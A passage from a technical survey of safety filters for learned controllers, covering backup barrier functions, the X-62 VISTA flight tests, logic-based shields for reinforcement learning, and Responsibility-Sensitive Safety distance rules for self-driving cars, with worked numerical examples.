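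A designer who didn't know the answer might start with the gap itself, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the action at all, so the layer has nothing to correct. The usual repair, a high-order barrier function, adds a second quantity

ψ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v

and keeps that non-negative too. The speed may then be at most α₁ times the gap. At the edge of this new set, the car has to brake at α₁v to stay inside. With α₁ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, that is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can do. The quadratic program then has no solution at the moment the car most needs one.

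Lowering α₁ to 0.5 makes the barrier valid for speeds up to 10 m/s, but the car must now keep a gap of 20 m at that speed, twice its stopping distance. If the same car can also reach 30 m/s, α₁ can be at most 1/6, and the required gap at 10 m/s grows to 60 m. The basic difficulty with hand-made barriers is that a permissive one may require impossible actions, and making it cautious enough to avoid this may leave the machine hardly able to work.

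Hsu and colleagues report that the available methods for designing barrier functions, including algebraic ones and learning from expert demonstrations, tend to work only for restricted classes of system and to scale poorly. Wherever the Hamilton-Jacobi value function is smooth, it is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set, but computing it still requires a grid over the state space.

### Building a barrier by simulating the fallback

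Designers can usually find some small invariant set, such as the states in which a car stands still clear of the obstacle. A backup barrier function enlarges that set while the machine runs. The layer simulates the fallback from the current state for T seconds and calculates

h_b(x) = the smaller of the lowest safety margin during the simulation and the margin by which the final state lies inside the small set.

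If h_b is non-negative, the fallback can reach the small set without failing on the way. All such states form a controlled-invariant set, because the fallback keeps the machine there using only actions the actuators can deliver. For the car with full braking as its fallback, the lowest gap in the simulation is d − v²/10, so simulation gives the right barrier without any algebra. As with a predictive filter's plan, the simulation has to be long enough for the car to stop.

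Model predictive shielding runs a similar simulation but uses it only to accept or reject an action. A backup barrier also measures how much margin is left, which allows gradual correction.

To set up the quadratic program, the layer must calculate how the simulated future would change if the present state were slightly different. With n state variables, this means solving n + n² differential equations in every period, or 72 for an aircraft model with eight variables. The program also needs a constraint for each of many points along the simulated path. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that this may be too much computation for an aircraft's computer, and that certification requirements may rule out solving such a large optimisation problem in flight.

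Blending avoids both burdens. The layer sends the actuators a weighted average,

u = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × fallback action, with λ = e^(−βh_b) inside the safe set.

Far from the edge, λ is close to zero and the generator's action passes through almost unchanged. At the edge, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control, which is enough to prove that the machine stays in the set. If β is 0.1 per metre, λ is 0.67 at 14 m and 10 m/s, and the layer changes the generator's +2 m/s² into braking at about 2.7 m/s².

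The weight depends on the state but not on the proposed action, so blending also changes harmless actions. If the generator were already braking at 4 m/s² in the same situation, the blend would brake at 4.7 m/s², while the quadratic program would leave the proposal unchanged. Blending can also cause oscillation at the edge of the safe set when the generator and the fallback push the system in opposite directions, as van Wijk and colleagues found in a simulation much like the car example. They derived a formula for the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions and used that λ instead. For the car at 14 m, this λ is 0.86, which gives an acceleration of −4 m/s². In their simulation, this method removed the oscillation and matched the full quadratic program.

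### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

The most demanding test of a backup barrier so far took place on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a blending layer called Guardrails, which they tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They flew fourteen scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, nobody had flown a controller that uses barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before. VISTA can fly under an AI pilot, but in these tests a human pilot supplied the commands, often with instructions to break the limits.

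Guardrails predicted the aircraft's motion with a simplified model of eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity). The model treats the jet as a point mass and leaves out wind. The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant height, in whichever direction was shorter. This turn leads the aircraft away from a geofence (a virtual wall around permitted airspace).

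| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Corrected commands stayed within the limits; the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild oscillation near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 s to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew along the fence without crossing it |
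| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, respecting both limits |
| Geofence, altitude and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Fence and floor held; the load factor slightly overshot again |

Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes. The overshoots in load factor occurred because Guardrails enforced that limit by capping the command rather than through the barrier, and the real actuators' behaviour was more complicated than the model assumed. A slightly lower cap would probably have prevented them. The oscillation came from blending, because λ rose and fell while the pilot kept pushing towards the limit. A stronger blend would have damped it, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also began to act rather far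 above the altitude floor.

These results are impressive because the pilot was deliberately trying to violate the limits and the model was so simple, but they don't give a failure rate. Even if the fourteen scenarios had been a random sample, fourteen successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. The proof covers any source of commands that responds continuously to the state, including many neural networks, but only for the simplified model. A learned generator could change its commands faster than a pilot can and excite aircraft behaviour that the model omits. Flying the same scenarios with the AI pilot would test this directly.

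### A library of fallbacks

A backup barrier depends on the quality of its fallback, and a change in conditions can make a good fallback useless. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a library of fallbacks in every period, such as stopping, changing lane to the left and changing lane to the right. Each fallback that avoids all known obstacles over the horizon defines a barrier condition. The layer picks the fallback whose condition leaves the largest range of acceptable actions, then solves a single quadratic program to find the action in that range closest to the generator's proposal.

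Kim and colleagues compared this rule with a variant that picks the fallback requiring the smallest correction, and with layers with only one fallback. The table gives the share of 100 simulated runs that failed in each task.

| Task | Library, largest range | Library, smallest correction | Best layer with one fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| Car meeting obstacles on black ice | 0% | 34% | 14% |
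| Drone in a warehouse, simplified dynamics | 0% | 82% | 68% |
| Drone among moving spheres, full dynamics | 0% | 16% | 1% |

In the hospital task, stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, which could escape only by entering a side room. The smallest-correction rule kept the robot on its route until it was too late to turn off. Minimal correction can cause this problem in general, because the safe action closest to the one the generator proposed may leave few options a second later.

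The comparison with single fallbacks is less informative. Kim and colleagues chose scenarios in which changing conditions could invalidate a fallback that was initially sound. For example, a robot that can only retrace its steps cannot outrun a faster stretcher. In the last task, where this problem was milder, one fallback did almost as well as the library. An older method with several backup barriers also avoided every failure on the ice, but it took an average of 494 ms per decision, compared with 6 ms for the library.

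The library also ran on a real rover and a real drone. The small rover moved among three walking people for three minutes. The drone made two flights, reaching 11 waypoints in each while avoiding 10 virtual obstacles in the first and 12 in the second. The drone's onboard computer took about 32 ms per decision.

The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary backup barrier's, because a simulation that stays clear of obstacles for three seconds doesn't show that the system will stay clear after that. Kim and colleagues recover a permanent guarantee only if every fallback ends in an invariant set, the resulting barriers are valid, and neither the dynamics nor the constraints change. If no fallback passes, the layer uses the one with the largest predicted margin, without a guarantee of safety.

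### Learning the value function

Neural networks can represent safety values for machines far too complex for a grid. The simplest way to train one is to compute V on a grid for small problems and train the network to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate V from experience, in simulation or on the machine. Hsu and colleagues note that a graded margin, such as the car's gap, lets the algorithm learn from near misses as well as crashes.

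Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, builds an upper bound on the value into the network. The value can never exceed the present margin, so the network learns only the non-negative amount to subtract from that margin. For the car, the layer would measure d directly and the network would learn v²/10. However inaccurate the network is, the layer can never classify a state inside a known obstacle as safe.

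A network can also train on the value equation itself, without any solved examples. But any constant no higher than the lowest margin satisfies the recursion for V everywhere, and such a constant gives no information about safety. Derajić found that training often settled on solutions of this kind, even for a pendulum with only two state variables.

The remedy was to add examples from a search. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the safest action can almost always be an extreme one, like full braking, so the search tries only combinations of extreme actions. An underwater vehicle with six control inputs has 64 such combinations per step. The search covers 40 steps and keeps only the 800 most promising sequences. It can be run for scattered states, without filling a grid.

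Derajić tested the resulting functions on 15 simulated systems with up to 13 state variables. The false-safe rate is the share of states the network classifies as safe from which the system still violates a constraint in simulation. This rate averaged below 1.2% on every system. For a landing rocket it was 1.2%, compared with 56% when the examples came from randomly sampled actions and 76% without examples.

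Even a small false-safe rate breaks the proof. If the network subtracts 8 m instead of 10 m for the car at 10 m/s, it accepts a gap of 9 m as safe, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s despite full braking. A 1% rate is an average over the states the tester sampled, not the chance of an accident per journey, and a generator that keeps pushing towards the edge may spend most of its time where the errors are. Derajić's filters also let the quadratic program violate the barrier condition at a penalty, so that it always returns an action. This keeps the machine running but departs further from the theory.

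### Learned and hand-made barriers compared

In simulations and hardware experiments on ground robots and drones, Derajić found that learned safety functions avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed methods. The advantage was clearest when obstacles moved or the controller planned only a short way ahead. Derajić limits this finding to the scenarios tested.

A barrier function can fail when the model it is derived from does not match the vehicle. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that a barrier derived from a simplified vehicle model was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes when the vehicle did not behave as modelled. In a separate test at 4 m/s, a planner alone was unsafe in 12 of 200 new obstacle layouts, and adding a learned barrier reduced that to zero.

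However, learning does not always make a layer safer. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), none of the 118 fast starts that a learned barrier accepted on two simulated aircraft-like vehicles ended in a collision. A carefully tuned high-order barrier with a backup check was equally safe, but the learned barrier was more permissive in the starting states it accepted.

A filter changes which states the machine visits, so a network trained on data collected without the filter learns about the wrong states. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which studies a robot hand turning objects, therefore collects its training data with the filter running. The method also adjusts the hand's actions gradually as the predicted safety margin shrinks, to avoid abrupt switches to the fallback.

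Statistical methods can recover some of the lost guarantee. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites work that uses conformal prediction to bound the errors of learned filters. In a simple version, the designer compares the network's predictions with known answers on a set of test states. If the network overestimates the car's margin by more than 0.8 m in only 1% of them, the layer can require a predicted margin of at least 0.8 m. The resulting probability holds only if the states the car meets in operation resemble the test states, and retraining the generator may change which states it meets.

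Hsu and colleagues describe how a worst-case guarantee is still possible if the network supplies only the fallback and the monitor uses reachable sets to check that fallback before accepting each action. A poor network then makes the monitor reject more safe actions, but the system remains safe as long as the dynamics model and the disturbance bound are correct.

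## Shields built from logical specifications

Some safety rules depend on the order and timing of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A shield can enforce these rules as well as the kind a barrier function can enforce, such as keeping a water tank from overflowing. Engineers write the rules in a formal logic, and a program computes the shield from these rules and a finite model of the machine and its surroundings. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learned controllers with a construction that later papers call the classical shield.

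### Writing the rules for a water tank

The usual specification language is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". For the example car, G(gap ≥ 0) forbids a collision.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves it at 0 to 1 litre per second and, while the valve is open, enters at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the rules are

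G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open)).

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

These are all safety rules in the technical sense, because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing can undo it. "The tank is eventually full" is a liveness rule. No finite period of operation violates it, so a classical shield does not enforce it.

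A program translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the observations and actions and stores just enough information to detect a violation. The valve rules need six states, because the automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or at least three.

### Solving the game

The shield also needs an abstraction, a finite model of what can happen after each action. The model must include everything the real system can do, but may include more. Pairing the automaton's states with the model's states gives a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who chooses the water flows. For the water tank, this game has 602 states.

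To solve it, the algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states that do not already break a rule, and repeats

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ from which some action keeps every possible next state in Wᵢ

until a pass removes nothing. The states that remain form the winning region. This is the largest safe set of the finite model, and the procedure is a yes-or-no version of the grid calculation in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

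Suppose the model counts water in whole litres. The first pass removes states in which the valve must stay open for one more second and the tank holds at least 98 litres, because the level could reach 100. The second pass removes states in which the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the tank holds at least 96 litres. The same two passes also remove states in which the valve must stay closed for one more second at 1 litre, or for two more seconds at 2 litres. A third pass removes no more states.

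Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 litres with the valve required to stay open for two more seconds, which is a removed state. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. For the same reason, it blocks closing the valve below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has exactly these limits, although they were not written into the rules.

### Before or after the choice

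A preemptive shield gives the generator a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the generator choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. For example, when a water tank holds 95 litres and its valve is closed, a preemptive shield allows only "close". If the generator chooses "open" in the same state, a post-posed shield sends "close" to the valve instead.

A preemptive shield works only with a generator that can accept a new list of safe actions at every step. A post-posed shield can supervise a finished model that has no information about the shield, so it fits the black-box approach better. The generator can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

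During training, the learning algorithm can penalise a rejected proposal or assign it the reward received for the replacement. Neither method guarantees that unsafe proposals will stop, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that both designs are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the system never breaks the rules as long as the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far could then force a violation. A coarse abstraction permits more such environments, so a shield can interfere minimally in this sense and still block many harmless actions.

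The early experiments were small. A simulated car learned to drive round a block with a shield that took two seconds to compute. It never crashed, while an unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about oxygen and surfacing without changing the learner's performance. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reports that Giacobbe and colleagues later wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games and obtained the safest agents available for those games at the time.

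### Accepting some risk

In many situations every action carries some risk, and a shield that demands absolute safety cannot help. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. For every action a, a program computes val(a), the probability of a violation if the controller takes a now and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

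δ × val(a) ≤ the val of the safest action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a pedestrian stands near the road, and the risk is 1% if the car brakes, 2% if it holds its speed and 10% if it accelerates. With δ = 0.4, the shield allows risks up to 2.5%, so it blocks only acceleration.

The relative rule always allows the safest action, so the generator always has at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action. But the relative rule does not limit the total risk, because val(a) assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two avoidable risks of 10% followed by an unavoidable one of 10%. Taking either avoidable risk alone raises the probability of failure from 10% to 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. Taking both raises it to 1 −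 0.9³, or 27.1%, although the safest policy would have kept it at 10%.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man with a lookahead of ten steps. During training, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts. With four ghosts, the shield improved scores, but the learner won no games with or without it, because ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded.

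### Analysing only the states just ahead

Computing a shield in advance requires analysing every state where it might be needed. Jansen and colleagues left out everything irrelevant to safety, but a classic Pac-Man maze still had about 10¹² states, and the largest shield took almost six hours to compute.

In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues analyse only the states the machine could soon reach. A warehouse robot in a corridor has nothing to decide before the next crossing, so the computer can use that time to calculate the risk of each direction the robot could take there. The method evaluates every option, unlike model predictive shielding, which tests one proposal against one fallback.

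The shield was tested on a two-player version of Snake. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 calculations, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. With a 15-step horizon, the shielded learner won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without a shield.

The guarantee is again relative to the safest option, and it covers only the steps within the horizon. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues adds that there is no limit on how long a calculation may take, so the method suits machines that can safely wait for it to finish. A robot can usually stop at a crossing, but a car travelling at 10 m/s would also need a stored plan to follow during the calculation.

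### Why no shield is perfect for a risk limit

A limit on total risk creates a problem that better computation cannot solve. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B. In each room, one action is harmless and the other causes an accident, and the specification permits an accident probability of 50%. A policy that chooses the dangerous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always has an accident.

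When the robot proposes the dangerous action in room A, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with one acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it must block the dangerous action in room B, which interferes with the other acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that no shield can always enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 without interfering with any acceptable policy. The classical shield can do this when the limit is zero.

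They solve this by deciding in advance which risks to permit. They start with the classical shield and add choices from the generator's log one at a time. They keep a choice only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. An online version needs no log and adds choices after each run. Adding them during a run would break the guarantee, because the shield could permit the dangerous action in room A on some runs and in room B on others.

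The table shows their results for a simulated delivery drone with a risk limit of 20% and a generator that ignored safety. The additive shield is a variant of the relative rule, but limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
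| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The additive shield broke the limit, while the classical one blocked almost four-fifths of the actions. The new shields did much better, but they need a lot of data. In most tasks, though not this one, their permissiveness came close to its maximum within 40,000 construction steps.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets a strict guarantee in another way. It adds safety information to the state so that the generator can account for its remaining safety requirement, and it restricts the generator's choices in this larger model. The guarantee holds during and after training, and the best safe policy remains available, but the method requires knowing the safety-relevant probabilities.

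*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a range for each transition probability. Its shield allows an action if the risk over the next few steps stays below a fixed threshold even for the least favourable values in those ranges. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

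### Hand-written rules on a simulated highway

Engineers can also write an enforcer's rules by hand. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues wrote such rules for the pretrained driving agents of a 2025 case study. Under their main rule, the car must slow down whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the minimum given by a traffic formula.

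Without the enforcer, the agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs. With it, they crashed in 1 of 800. But 200 of the 210 crashes involved agents whose training had rewarded collisions. The ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200 runs without the enforcer and in none of 400 with it.

The one remaining crash happened because the enforcer received data on only the four closest vehicles ahead, so the car in the controlled vehicle's lane appeared in that data late, and the enforcer could act only once a second. No crash occurred when it acted twice a second, including in 50 additional runs.

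The enforcer changed between 15% and 63% of the actions, depending on the agent and the rules, so in some runs it controlled much of the driving. Under the most cautious rule, an ordinary agent covered 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without the enforcer. The agent tended to slow to a stop when it had no vehicle in view, and the rule did not require it to speed up. With a rule for speeding up, it covered 1,440 m.

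Bombarda and colleagues tried to prove temporal-logic properties of their rules, but the model checker could not verify them. They then proved simpler invariants, such as that the software always outputs a command to slow down when the gap is too small. These proofs confirm that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent every collision. A synthesised shield would come with a proof that its rules always hold, but only for a finite model of the highway, which would have to be built first.

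### The cost of a finite model

A finite model of the example car has to divide speeds and gaps into cells, here 0.5 m/s and 1 m wide. Braking from 10 m/s takes 20 periods, and the car moves less than a metre in each. But even a small movement may take it into the next gap cell, so the model has to count a whole cell of gap as lost every period. The shield then requires a gap of 20 m instead of 10 m. Gap cells of 0.1 m reduce this to 11 m but give ten times as many states.

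Coarser speed cells are worse because one period of braking may leave the car in the same cell, for example if cells are 1 m/s wide. In the model, the car might then never stop however long it brakes, so the shield would keep it parked.

Könighofer and colleagues point out in their survey that no algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer for every machine with continuous motion. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) therefore states a robot's rules directly over continuous states and actions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a sequence of barrier functions to enforce timed tasks, such as regular recharging, while a simulated robot learns.

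Even a shield that fits in memory may be too large for an engineer to inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains a shield's decisions with decision trees that are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields mainly to a lack of accessible tools, and offers a library that connects shield synthesis to standard training software. Better tools should help, but engineers still have to supply the model. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), much of the work on shielding assumes that the safety-relevant part of the model is fully known.

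### Missing hazards and impossible rules

A shield does not protect against hazards that its specification leaves out. The *Seaquest* shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but neither of the shield's rules covered the objects that could destroy the submarine.

A false assumption about the environment is just as serious. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the algorithm does nothing to keep the machine safe after that point.

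Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when methane is present, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield's behaviour is undefined. Removing the assumption makes the specification unrealisable, meaning no controller can satisfy it, because the pump would have to be on and off at once.

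Georgescu and colleagues' system checks for broken assumptions while the machine runs. When it finds one, it pauses the learned agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If the specification is then unrealisable, it weakens a guarantee as well and computes a new shield. In tests on the mine pump and *Seaquest*, agents with this adaptive shield obeyed the logical rules and earned close to the best possible reward.

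Automatic repair seems reasonable when it weakens a minor rule. In the mine, however, the new rules have to permit either running the pump while methane is present or leaving the water high, and engineers should make that choice before the mine opens. The repair also takes time, and a moving car cannot pause while a program rewrites its safety rules.

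## Distance rules and trajectory checks for road traffic

A shield is only as reliable as its assumptions about its surroundings, and on a road most of those assumptions concern other people. Suppose the example car is in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot get out of the way. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this case to show that absolute safety, meaning that no accident can follow an action, is impossible in traffic. Cars get into such positions on every motorway with more than two lanes, so a designer who wanted to rule them out would have to keep the car off the road.

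### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, then a division of Intel, and called their answer Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It gives up the goal of never being in a crash and aims for a car that never causes one. The model is the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

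- Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the result as a contract. The proof that one car is safe assumes that the other cars follow the rules. The car's designer must show that it follows them too, so that other designers can assume the same of it. If every car follows the rules, no car crashes. The contract does not cover some events, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the car ahead and stops it instantly.

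### How far behind is far enough

For one car following another in a single lane, the worst reasonable case begins when the leader brakes hard. The follower may speed up during its response time ρ, and then it brakes at a moderate rate.

Let v₁ be the follower's speed and v₂ the leader's. The follower accelerates at no more than a while responding and then brakes at b or harder. The leader brakes at no more than B. Until they stop, the two cars cover at most (follower) and at least (leader) these distances:

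follower, responding: v₁ρ + aρ²/2

follower, braking: (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b)

leader, braking: v₂² / (2B)

The safe distance is what the follower needs minus what the leader needs, or zero if that is negative:

d = max{0, v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)}.

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop, but it also rules out a collision before then. RSS assumes that b is smaller than B, so once the two cars reach the same speed, the leader slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and a designer needs to check only those two moments.

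Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower responds within 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader may brake at up to 8 m/s².

follower, responding: 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5² / 2 = 10.25 m

follower, braking: 21² / 8 = 55.13 m

leader, braking: 20² / 16 = 25 m

safe distance: 10.25 + 55.13 − 25 = 40.4 m

If a wet road cuts the follower's own braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance grows to 58.8 m.

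For a stationary obstacle, the leader's term is zero. With the example car's figures (10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², a response within one 0.1 s period), the formula gives 11.41 m, exactly the gap at which the Simplex monitor switched to the fallback. For a moving leader, RSS also subtracts the distance the leader still needs to stop, which relies on an assumption about the other vehicle's braking.

The formula fails if the follower can brake harder than the leader. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and approaches a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that never brakes harder than 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 56.25 − 50 = 6.25 m. But the car keeps closing on the lorry for the first 2.5 s of braking and needs 12.5 m. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, credit Sidorenko and colleagues with deriving formulas for both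 cases in 2022.

### The required response

When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a response. For up to ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until it stops or the gap is safe again. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. The leader may not brake harder than B.

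The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes uses induction over stretches of time, each starting when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe, no collision can happen, because the gap has to become unsafe before it reaches zero. If it becomes unsafe, the follower starts its response at the moment when the gap equals the safe distance, and the formula guarantees that the response ends without a collision. The follower then either has a safe gap or stays stationary until it has one, and the argument repeats. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex works the same way, except that under the distance rule the plan is always to brake.

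People can make mistakes in such proofs, especially in more complicated scenarios. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) therefore formalises RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion, and proves that the rule for driving along a lane is safe and optimal. It also converts the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof.

In heavy traffic, the car applies the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and follows the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because no response requires a car to speed up. If RSS also required a car to accelerate when another approached fast from behind, the car could face contradictory requirements, and the designer would have to analyse all the vehicles together.

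Cars driving side by side never have a safe lengthways distance between them, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if both distances are too small, and the response depends on which one became unsafe last. A car that drifts too close to its neighbour has to stop drifting, while one that comes up too close behind has to brake.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The most common objection to RSS is that its guarantee depends on parameters someone has to choose. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the 20 m/s example. The last column gives the traffic a lane could carry if every vehicle were 5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance.

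| Assumption | Safe distance | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Leader may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Response takes 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Own braking only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 1,130 |
| Leader may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Cautious assumptions can thus reduce a lane's capacity by more than a third, and a manufacturer that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has a motive to choose optimistic ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with separate values for wet or icy roads.

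A second reply is that the figures contain a reserve, except on ice, because they assume moderate braking at 4 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs only 37.8 m to stop from the moment the leader brakes, so a gap of 40.4 m is enough even if the leader stops instantly.

In April 2022 the engineering body IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, on what developers should assume about other road users. For a set of common scenarios, it lists the kinds of behaviour that a safety model must take into account, but it does not prescribe RSS or any other model. According to slides on the final draft (IEEE, 2022), a model for following another vehicle must include, for example, a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it must include limits on walking speed, on how quickly the person may change direction and on response time. The standard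 covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning that it is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

The slides give the limits as symbols rather than numbers, and a separate document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing values. Two developers could therefore follow the standard and still keep very different distances. Regulators had set hardly any values when the draft was finished. The slides cite a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation that treats braking above 5 m/s² by a lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre. According to IEEE's working group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

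A single set of values may never suit every road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes barrier functions that account for such context-dependent norms, for use as a safety filter behind a learned planner. This should make the filter less obstructive, but norms learned from human drivers may include their bad habits, such as following too closely.

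### Rules around a learned planner

Hasuo shows that RSS fits the Simplex architecture almost without change. The monitor checks the distance conditions, and the fallback carries out the required response. But each RSS rule covers only one of a great many scenario types and needs its own proof. Where no rule applies, the generator runs without supervision. Hasuo still considers a partial list worthwhile, because a proved rule stays valid for decades and the list can only grow.

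Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes the bolder claim that a car with RSS around any driving policy will never cause an accident. It also predicts that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times better than human drivers. The guarantee follows from the mathematics only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly, its brakes perform as assumed and the rules cover the situation. The prediction needs evidence about how often those conditions fail, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

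*RTA-IR* (2023) combines RSS with a generator trained to imitate expert demonstrations. A decision module based on RSS switches control to one of two verifiable safety controllers when the generator's command is unsafe, and switches back once conditions are safe again. In one driving task at two traffic densities, the system was safer and more efficient than the baseline. This result is encouraging, but a single task covers few of the scenarios a car meets.

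An earlier system went onto public roads. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network outputs a trajectory, and a rule-based layer runs three groups of checks on it:

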